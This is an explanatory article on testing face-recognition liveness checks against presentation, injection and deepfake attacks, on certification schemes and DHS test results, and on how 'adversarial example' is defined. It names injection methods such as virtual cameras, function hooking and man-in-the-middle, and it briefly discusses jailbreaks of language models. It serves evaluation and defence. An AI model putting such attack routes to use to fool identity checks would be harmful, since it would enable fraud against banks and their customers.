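Deepfakes make the labels more confusing. The FIDO Alliance has added deepfake video to two of its levels of presentation attack (*Biometrics Requirements v4.0*, 2024, revision history). In a presentation attack, the tester plays the video on a screen in front of the camera. A product could pass by detecting the screen and still accept the same video from a virtual camera, so a buyer who reads that a product resisted deepfakes has to ask how the tester delivered the video.

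Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and the European Association for Biometrics were already examining injection attacks in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. On 26 November 2024, the European standards body CEN published a test method, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, usually called CEN/TS 18099. The US laboratory iBeta began offering tests against it in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

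Counting from 2021, a published method took three to four years to appear, and iBeta's test took about five. Some buyers may have had a shorter wait if other laboratories offered tests earlier. Counting from iProov's public warning in 2019 adds two years to both figures, and counting from the 2001 list makes the wait for a method 23 years. The wait was also long for presentation attacks, as the first edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 appeared in 2017, 15 years after a German magazine fooled a webcam product with photographs on a laptop.

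An international standard for injection tests, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European one. The French standards body proposed it, and members voted on the proposal between 1 October and 24 December 2024, according to ISO's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024). In June 2026 ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed it as a working draft, and the committee planned to publish it in 2027. A working draft normally has to go through at least two more rounds of comments and votes, so that date leaves the committee little time to resolve disagreements. A separate standard for testing deepfake detection, ISO/IEC 26655, was at an earlier stage.

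The European method doesn't replace the older tests. According to a notice from BSI, the British standards body, the method doesn't evaluate cryptography, and it leaves out presentation attacks because ISO/IEC 30107 covers them. A buyer who wants assurance against both masks and virtual cameras therefore needs two sets of results.

Two other sets of rules influence what sellers test. SP 800-63-4, the digital identity guidelines that NIST completed in 2025, calls for independent evaluation of biometrics and for controls that check whether images come from a real camera. The FIDO Alliance has brought version 5.0 of its requirements closer to these guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). Level 2 tests now require more subjects and set lower limits on false acceptance and false rejection. These changes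 give buyers better estimates of how often a product rejects honest users and accepts impostors who don't try to imitate anyone, but they don't cover injection attacks.

### Who is responsible for the video

The same article reports a talk by Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, the laboratory that tested iProov's product. He said attackers can inject images in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or between the app and the remote service that makes the decision. He listed six methods:

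- software that imitates a camera
- hardware that imitates a camera
- an external video capture card
- a program that emulates a phone
- *function hooking*, which replaces the captured data inside the app
- a *man-in-the-middle* attack, which replaces it in transit

Some attack methods are much weaker than others, and Allgrove said that emulators mostly fail against current detectors. A laboratory that tested only with emulators could therefore report excellent results while telling the buyer almost nothing about how well the product resists stronger attacks.

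Sellers also disagree about which of these routes they have to defend. Allgrove said some consider the data outside their responsibility once their app has processed it. A bank might buy a liveness check from one company, an app from another and a decision service from a third, each with good test results, and find that nobody has tested the connection between the app and the decision service. The bank can prevent this by naming a responsible company for each of Allgrove's three points before signing the contracts.

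The fakes in a test can also be unrealistic. Stephanie Schuckers, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, said that in most of the deepfake collections her group had examined, the fakes didn't match the person they were supposed to imitate, so the face matcher would have rejected many of them anyway. A detector that catches such fakes may do worse against a good face swap, so the test can make the whole system look safer than it is.

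Some companies now combine several kinds of test. In Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation*, the software company Innovatrics reports a renewed Level 2 certificate for presentation attacks from CLR Labs and a 16-day attempt by hired hackers to get injected video past its product. The hackers had no access to the source code. According to the companies, the hackers tried replacing the camera feed, altering the running program and other methods, and all of them failed. The test gives no error rate and covers only one team's ideas, and the companies chose to publish it. But hackers who can pick their own methods may find an unanticipated attack that a laboratory following a fixed test plan would probably miss.

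Forecasts of the scale of the problem deserve more suspicion. A 2026 market report forecasts more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. Biometric Update, which reported this figure, co-published the market report. The forecast doesn't show how many attacks would succeed, and a single program that retries automatically could account for millions of attacks.

### What the Homeland Security tests found

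The US Department of Homeland Security has tested many remote identity products against the same attacks at its test facility in Maryland. Unlike a certificate, these tests show how much products differ.

In its first series, the department tested 21 liveness products, which it had picked to represent the state of the art, with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Six were *active*, meaning they ask the user to do something such as move her head, and 15 were *passive*, meaning they judge a picture or video without such a request. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive products stopped every attack. The median error on screens and printed photographs was 2%, but one product missed 88% of these attacks, even though printed photographs are about the cheapest attack there is.

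The next series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025, tested six active and 12 passive products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that results again varied widely. Three of the active products met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. Only one of the passive products did, although eight met the standard for accepting genuine users. That one, Paravision's, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active product stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit.

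At a webinar on 30 September 2026, the department summarized how the rally's products performed. The figures below come from Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. The document and liveness figures are for the median product.

| Check | Genuine users accepted | Fraud detected |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents |
| Liveness | 96% | 53% of the most successful attack |
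| Face matches document | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |

Multiplying the three acceptance rates gives 0.79 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 75%, which agrees with the department's estimate that one in four legitimate users failed to complete the process. The 99.99% figure for matching applies to impostors who don't try to resemble the victim. In the first series, impostors similar to the victim in age, sex and race succeeded ten times as often as random ones.

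The 53% is the most important figure for an attacker, because if she knows which fake works best, she has a 47% chance of passing the median liveness check. If she also needs a counterfeit document and the two checks are independent, her chance falls to about 6%, before counting the face comparison. If she has a stolen genuine document, there is no counterfeit to detect, so a good document product would do little to make up for a poor liveness product.

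### The same product in a dark room

A certificate's assumptions can also fail for genuine users. Howard, Plesh and colleagues, who work for the department and its test laboratory, tested nine passive products on 634 volunteers with three models of phone (*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, 2026). They measured how often each product mistook a genuine user for an attacker, without staging any attacks, and judged each product by its result on the worst of the three phones.

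The sellers had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine users. With office lighting and staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine products stayed below the benchmark of 3%. When volunteers followed instructions in an app instead, four stayed below it. In near darkness, with staff guiding the volunteers, only one did. One product rejected no genuine users in office light. In near darkness, it rejected 66% of them on an iPhone 14 but only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

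Howard and colleagues warn that an operator may respond to such complaints by making the product less strict, which would let more attacks through in good light too. The error rates on a certificate would then apply to settings that the operator no longer uses. A buyer should therefore ask which settings the laboratory tested, and repeat the attack tests after changing the settings.

### Testing with other companies' deepfakes

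In September 2026 the department announced a second rally that includes AI-generated documents and deepfakes. It plans to test about twice a year and to update its masks and other physical attacks regularly. Applications for the liveness and deepfake tests should open in December, with testing continuing into 2027.

In the deepfake test, each company that enters a detector will contribute 1,000 fake images that its own product catches but other products may miss. The department wants to know whether detectors work on fakes from methods they weren't built for. This is close to the research practice of withholding whole kinds of attack from training, and it gives more information about new attacks than a fixed list can. Each detector's score will have to leave out the images its own company contributed, since the company will have chosen fakes that the detector catches.

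Even this test may not cover injection properly, because judging whether an image is fake is different from checking that it came from the camera. A perfect deepfake detector would accept a replayed recording of the real customer, since the recording contains no fake face.

### Are certificates worth having?

The product that missed 88% of screens and printed photographs is a good argument for certification. Buyers could not easily have told it apart from products that missed 2%, and any sensible pass mark would have excluded it. Certification can therefore remove products that are vulnerable to the cheapest attacks from the market, even if it does nothing about expensive attacks. Certificates also expire, and their version numbers show which requirements applied. A buyer in late 2026 can see that iProov's certificate used version 4.0 and ask for a test under a newer version.

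Companies may build products just to pass the test. Howard and colleagues point out that developers can train on public collections of attacks, so their products do better on those collections than on new data. Homeland Security keeps its test data secret for this reason.

A seller can also get a good certificate by luck if it submits a product repeatedly. Suppose a mask fools a product 2% of the time. The product then has about a 5% chance of rejecting the mask in all 150 attempts. If the seller could submit ten slightly different versions and keep the failures private, it would have nearly a 40% chance of at least one perfect score. A scheme can prevent this by publishing the number of submissions along with the result.

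Comparative tests have a similar problem when the results are anonymous. The department will hide company names by default in its second rally, but companies may identify themselves. Companies with good results have more reason to do this, so buyers will mostly hear from them. The department expects to publish names by default from the third rally.

Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* treats a laboratory pass as a baseline and the department's rally as the better guide for buyers. Paravision has an interest in saying this because it did very well in the rally, but the spread of results supports the claim. A pass shows that a product is above some minimum but not how far above, and many buyers will still read it as a promise of general security.

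### Comparing fraud rates

None of these tests measures how much fraud occurs once a product is in use. Companies that buy certified products may be larger, attract more criminals and look harder for fraud, so simply comparing their losses with other companies' could make certificates look useless or harmful. A better study would use a service that already runs one certified and one uncertified product, and assign new customers to them at random. If fraudsters opened one account in 1,000 through the uncertified product and half as many through the certified one, the study would need about 47,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large bank could enroll that many, but it would have to follow the accounts long enough for victims to complain.

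To learn whether certification helps against new attacks, investigators would also have to record how each fraud worked and whether the certificate's test had included that method. If certified products suffered less fraud even by methods missing from the test, buyers could reasonably treat a certificate as a sign of general quality. If the difference appeared only for methods in the test, buyers could rely on the certificate only for those methods.

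Homeland Security could answer part of the question sooner by publishing which of its anonymous products held certificates when it tested them, and comparing their error rates with those of the rest. It could also keep today's versions of the products and test them against the attacks it adds in 2027. If the products that do best now also did best in that test, a good result against known attacks would be some evidence of how well a product handles unknown ones.

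## What counts as an adversarial example

To compare fraud against certified and uncertified products, investigators have to sort each fraud by method, so they need agreed names for the methods. "Adversarial example" is a poor name because researchers, lawmakers and companies mean different things by it. If a seller promises that its product resists adversarial examples and a bank using it loses money to a face swap, the bank and the seller could reasonably disagree about whether the promise was broken.

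### Four definitions

Most research on defences uses a *small-change* definition. In the version that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, f is a model, x is a picture it classifies correctly, and x* is an adversarial example if

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

A computer can check both conditions without knowing the right answer for x*, because the definition assumes that a change no larger than ε does not affect the right answer.

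Evans (2018) objected to this definition in a security workshop talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* He argued that any model with a boundary between two answers has such examples, that the distance limit is an unnatural restriction on an attacker, and that the definition treats every example as equally valuable to the attacker. He counted six papers at the workshop that used the definition.

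Three others used a *same-truth* definition, which drops the distance limit and instead requires that the right answer stay the same. Researchers call the person or program that judges the right answer an *oracle*. Evans described a case in which the oracle can be automated. A program altered malicious PDF files at random, then opened each one in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on a virtual machine to check whether it still did the same harm. If it did, and a detector now classified it as harmless, the file was an adversarial example, however much it differed from the original. One simple insertion was enough to turn 162 of 500 files into adversarial examples.

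The *broad* definition covers any input designed to make a model err. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) adopts this definition and calls examples "grounded" if they start from an ordinary input. Master faces need not be grounded, because a generator can make them from scratch. The two narrower definitions can't classify a master face that has no original to compare it with.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses wording close to the broad definition. It describes "adversarial examples or model evasion" as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and lists them among the attacks that providers of high-risk systems must address where appropriate. The list has separate entries for poisoned training data, poisoned models and attacks on confidentiality. The article also includes a more general requirement that systems be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to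 alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as searching street video for wanted people. But that entry exempts systems whose only purpose is to verify that a person is who she claims to be, so it doesn't cover a phone's face unlock or a typical remote identity check. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

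### Five attacks, sorted

| Attack | Small change | Same truth, different answer | Any input designed to cause a mistake | Article 15's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses | No, by ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary disguise | No | Yes, if the truth is who wears it | Yes, if she wears it to fool the software | Yes, if she wears it to fool the software |
| Morph | Usually not | Unclear, because it shows two people | Yes | Yes |
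| Injected face swap | No | Yes, if the truth is who sits at the device | Yes, if the mistake is the model's | Yes, if the mistake is the model's |
| Cloaked photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fits "data poisoning" better |

Of the five, only the cloaked photograph clearly fits the small-change definition, and only its maker is usually trying to protect herself. The fit is still imperfect, because the system makes its mistake later, on an ordinary picture of her.

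The choice of norm can also change what counts as an adversarial example. Some researchers measure distance by the number of pixels that differ (the ℓ0 norm). The 2016 glasses changed 6.5% of the pixels, which could count as a small change by that measure.

A morph is hard to classify because the model may have judged the picture correctly. The model measures resemblance, and the picture resembles both men. The mistake is to conclude that the traveller is the person to whom the passport office issued the passport. The gate's camera also takes an unaltered picture of the traveller's face, and the altered one has been in the passport's chip for months or years.

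Injected video makes this difficulty worse. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters feed the right face into identity checks through virtual cameras* (2026) points out that criminals can inject stolen photographs and videos without altering them. A face matcher is right to report a match between a genuine video of a customer and her stored picture. If the service also has a model that judges whether the video is live, that model makes a mistake. If it doesn't, the system fails even though none of its models has made a mistake. Whether the attack counts as an adversarial example would matter less under Article 15, because the general sentence about exploiting vulnerabilities seems to cover virtual cameras anyway.

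This case is common. Biometric Update's *Persona sees 'fraud slop' pale next to simple presentation attacks* reports that the identity company Persona analysed more than 27 million fraudulent selfies from the first half of 2026 and found that attackers injected videos of real people more often than AI-generated ones. Injection accounted for 10.3% of the selfies, including 3.5% that were AI-generated. If the other 6.8% showed real people, injected videos of real people were about twice as common as AI-generated ones. The article also says attackers were "194 percent more likely" to use real people, which would mean nearly three times as likely, so someone may have misread a ratio of 1.94. The data cover only attacks that Persona caught, and the ones it missed may look different.

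None of the four definitions covers a customer who completes an identity check because a scammer has told her to. Her face, her document and the video are all genuine, and every model gives the right answer.

### When a small change alters the truth

The small-change definition assumes that no change within ε alters the right answer. If one does, a model with a mathematical certificate for that distance must be wrong on at least one of the two inputs, the original or the changed one, because the certificate guarantees that it gives both the same answer.

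Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They chose it because it was the only picture collection on which anyone had made models resist large changes. Their attack tried to change which digit people saw, and it didn't use the model at all:

1. Take a picture of a digit, such as an 8.
2. Find pictures of other digits, and shift or rotate each one slightly to line it up with the 8.
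3. Choose the one closest to the 8.
4. Change the 8 towards it, without altering any pixel by more than the limit.

The researchers made 100 pictures this way for each limit, and one of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original. With a limit of 0.4, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of pictures and the manual one on 88%.

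The researchers then tested a published model certified for that same limit. Its developers had proved that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated pictures, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the certificate. But its labels matched what people now saw on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade pictures, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits.

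The attack didn't break the proof, which was correct. The certificate's developers had assumed that pictures with different right answers lie at least two radii apart, an assumption that Mangal and colleagues state openly in their defence of certification. It is false for these digits at a radius of 0.4.

With a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave the same label as people to 33% of the pictures whose digit had changed, while a network trained to resist changes of that size did so for none. Those figures come from only about 20 pictures, but other defended models also did worse than the undefended one, and models trained against larger changes did worse still. Even training against changes below 0.1 made a model more vulnerable than one with no defence.

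Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how tidy the data is. In general, for example, the number of bright pixels is a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and small changes to the image barely affect the count. A model that must ignore small changes learns to rely on clues like that. Rotating and shifting the training pictures reduced the problem but did not remove it.

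A better measure of distance won't solve the problem either. An ideal measure would place every picture closer to all pictures with the same correct label than to any picture with a different one. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing one is as hard as solving the whole recognition task.

### Whose face is it?

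The correct label for an image of a digit depends only on the image. If nearly everyone reads an altered image as a 5, it is a 5, and the model should change its answer. For a face image, the correct label is the person who was in front of the camera, which is a fact outside the image.

Suppose an attacker edits a photograph of herself until everyone who looks at it sees a certain film star. By the measure that Tramèr and colleagues used, a model that still identifies the attacker is wrong, because people now see someone else. Although ignoring a change that misleads people is a fault in a digit reader, it can be useful in face recognition, and an operator would consider it excellent security here.

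Identical twins pose the reverse problem. Two passport photographs of one woman, taken years apart in different light, may differ more than a photograph of her and one of her twin taken on the same day. A certificate with a large enough radius would guarantee that the model gives the twins the same name, and an observer comparing the pictures might not notice the error.

Current radii are far too small for this to happen. On a picture of 112 by 112 pixels, the earlier radius of 0.64 doesn't cover a change of one step to every value, and two photographs of the same person differ by more than that. If they typically differed by 0.1 per value, the distance between them would be about 19, or 30 times the radius.

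Certificates large enough to cover the printed glasses could have the problem that Gilmer and colleagues found with digits. They would need a radius of about 15, which allows every value to change at once by 0.077, or about 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of size 19. They also cite work in which changes of up to 25 steps per value reliably misled people about small photographs. Neither example involves faces, but they suggest that a ball large enough to contain the glasses could also contain pictures of other people.

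The same-truth definition does not rely on distances, but it needs an oracle, and people are unreliable oracles for faces. If the participants in the Lincoln experiments defined the truth, about half of the morphs they saw would count as correct matches. A laboratory can do better by recording who sat for each photograph. An operator has no such record for a fraudster, and in the morph case the official record contains the fraud. The operator can apply the same-truth definition only after an investigation establishes who was there.

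### What practitioners understand

Companies that build and buy these systems may not share the researchers' vocabulary. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organizations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, reports that these organizations came from 11 industries and that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to making models robust.

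For *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and found that many mixed up attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. The practitioners also thought about whole workflows, while most research papers cover a single model. Their view is useful for face recognition, because someone who thinks only about the model will miss a virtual camera, which is both an ordinary security problem and an attack on a workflow.

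Larger surveys followed. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that their prior knowledge of the subject influenced which threats they perceived. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues compared the six most studied attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they normally would.

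Raff and colleagues go further, claiming that most practitioners are "completely unfamiliar" with the issues. They cite the 15 interviews and a survey by Boenisch and colleagues (2021), which found relatively low awareness. Fifteen interviews are too few to show what most practitioners know, and low awareness isn't complete unfamiliarity. Both studies also asked about machine learning security in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how a bank's purchasing department would read "adversarial example" in a contract.

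A misreading there could be expensive. Raff and colleagues work out when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If all errors cost the same, every attack beats the ordinary model, and the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others, the robust model is worthwhile only if the accuracy it gives up is less than

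A · p

This ignores the extra computation that training requires. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse overall.

Raff and colleagues use the small-change definition. Suppose an identity-check service finds that 2% of its submissions are fraudulent, all of them masks and replayed videos. A manager using the broad definition would enter 2% for p and accept a loss of up to 1.9 points of accuracy. If the model she buys resists only small pixel changes, it will stop few of those frauds. For that model, p should be zero, so no loss of accuracy is worthwhile. The formula works under either definition, but the same definition must apply to both p and the defence.

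### Keeping a shared meaning

The simplest remedy is to state the threat model behind every claim. Evans recommended designing defences around clear definitions of what the attacker wants and can do. Stated threat models can still be hard to compare, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose ranking attackers by what they know about the model, its data, its training and its defences. One attacker ranks above another if she can work out everything the other knows. If each knows something the other doesn't, they are left unranked.

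Other remedies are shared resources. Carlini and colleagues (2019) published a checklist for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. RobustBench is a public ranking of robust models, all tested with the same standard set of attacks. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), names and numbers kinds of attack. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ISO/IEC 2382-37 is the international vocabulary of biometrics, and the standards for presentation attacks add their own terms.

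| Remedy | Who maintains it | How a new attack enters | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | Whoever makes the claim | They write a new one | Common in papers, but hard to compare |
| Checklist | Its authors | They revise the document | Researchers cite it widely |
| RobustBench | Academic researchers | They add a new category | More than 120 models tested |
| NIST taxonomy | NIST and outside co-authors | A new edition, after a literature review and public comments | Voluntary, and meant to inform other standards |
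| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | Someone reports an incident or a demonstration | Published case studies, including one on faces |
| Biometric vocabulary | An ISO/IEC committee | National standards bodies vote | Laboratories use the terms in test reports |

Researchers find it easier to cite the checklist than to follow it. A year after it appeared, Tramèr and others defeated 13 defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. They chose the 13 for their teaching value, so the result doesn't show how often such tests fail.

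RobustBench defines "robust" precisely, but mostly in terms of small pixel changes, so it may reinforce the habit of treating those as the only adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues complain that researchers have no ready benchmark for studying a complete system. The Homeland Security tests partly meet that need for remote identity checks, but they cover only one use of one technology.

The NIST taxonomy is most useful here for its numbers. Two investigators who both write "NISTAML.022" mean evasion, even if they use different names for it. But the index has no separate entries for masks, morphs or injected video, and no obvious place for an unaltered video from a virtual camera. NIST also compiled the taxonomy partly from research papers and may repeat their exaggerations. Its introduction lists, among well-known cases, people wearing glasses whom software misidentified "in high-security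 settings". If this refers to the 2016 experiment with eyeglass frames, it is an exaggeration, because the wearers were three researchers in a windowless room.

NIST updates the taxonomy slowly. It published a first draft in October 2019 (NIST, 2019) and replaced it with another in 2023. The notes to NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) report an error on the page where the index begins and leave the correction to a later edition. In November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition (NIST, 2026), with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on AI agents and indexes attacks on them separately, so face recognition is unlikely to be its priority. It also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the last edition used "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order requires federal agencies to make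 this change. Searching both editions therefore requires both terms.

ATLAS already covers injection. One of its case studies describes two people in China who used a hijacked camera feed to get past a tax authority's face recognition and collected about $77 million with fake invoices. In the sorting table, this is an attack on the route to the model, but ATLAS includes it without requiring anyone to decide whether the video was an adversarial example.

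A catalogue that adds attacks only after an incident or a demonstration will always list an unforeseen attack too late. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026) describes a general cybersecurity catalogue that lists only techniques nobody has yet seen in real attacks. Its highest tier requires working code, the middle one a technical argument, and the lowest a lead from research. The catalogue is at version 0.1, so it has no track record to judge. A similar list for face recognition could have included live face swaps while they were still a laboratory technique, but it would also fill up with attacks that never happen unless its editors removed old entries.

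The biometric vocabulary has the best evidence of use, since the error rates in laboratory reports depend on it. Testers can also use it without settling the argument about truth, because to record a presentation attack they need to know only what the attacker did and why. Its drawback is that each term covers only one route of attack, so the committee needed a new standard for injection.

### A taxonomy for selfie fraud

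The newest attempt, and the closest to the attacks in this field, is a taxonomy of fraud in selfie checks that Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched in September 2026. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond 'deepfake'* that the taxonomy divides an attack into stages and draws on more than 3,800 examples. It is meant to give the industry a common language, partly because the term "deepfake" is misleading.

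Describing what a picture shows separately from how it reaches the system prevents a buyer from mistaking protection against injection for protection against deepfakes. In Persona's figures, 23.5% of fraudulent selfies contained AI-generated content. Attackers showed this content to a camera in 20% of fraudulent selfies and injected it in only 3.5%. A bank that bought protection against injection because it was worried about deepfakes would have dealt with about 15% of the AI-generated cases.

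It would also make sellers' statistics easier to compare. The security company Entrust reports a 165% yearly rise in deepfakes, according to Help Net Security, while iProov counts injection attacks. The two companies' figures can't be used to check each other, because Entrust's would include a deepfake shown on a screen but not an injected genuine video, while iProov's would include only the injected video.

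Persona will have to change some of its own terminology. In February, Persona (2026) wrote that it tends to classify AI-generated faces as "synthetic faces or face morphs". A border agency uses "morph" for a picture that blends two real people, and a defence against morphs in passports has little to do with invented faces in account applications. The taxonomy was only two months old in November 2026, so other companies have had little time to adopt it. Competitors may hesitate to use categories that Persona helped to write, though the university's involvement may reassure them.

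### How the term loosened with language models

Researchers who moved from images to language models kept the same vocabulary. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando and colleagues argue that the move made the problems less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. When an attack makes small changes to pixels, a program can check whether the changes stayed within the limit and whether the model's answer changed. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, has no natural limit on its length or wording, and someone has to judge whether the result is harmful enough to count.

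Two research groups can report different success rates for the same jailbreak because they use different criteria for success. Rando and colleagues note that progress was slow even when the problem was well defined, and warn that another decade of work may achieve little.

NIST's 2025 index avoids some of this by listing evasion only among attacks on systems that predict or classify. For systems that generate text or pictures, it lists "prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" instead. Face recognition had a milder version of the same problem from the start. A disguise has no natural limit either, but researchers who know who their volunteers are can at least check whether the system identified them correctly.

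### What agreement would change

Some disputes would disappear if buyers, sellers and investigators agreed on terms. Today, the number of adversarial examples among Persona's 27 million selfies could be near zero under the small-change definition and near 27 million under the broad one. If a contract replaced "adversarial example" with a list (pixel changes up to a stated distance, masks, morphs, injected video), both sides would know what the seller had promised. Shared terms would also let researchers combine fraud reports from several companies, which the proposed studies of certification would need.

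Agreeing on a definition wouldn't tell a laboratory what to test next. The broad definition covers attacks nobody has thought of, but no one can build a test from it. The small-change definition gives a tester an exact set of inputs, but the next disguise will probably fall outside that set. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presents as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems. An operator who follows that advice still needs to know who pays for the losses from an unanticipated attack. A contract can settle this without using the term "adversarial example" by making the seller responsible for a stated share of the losses whenever the system accepts the wrong person, whatever the cause.
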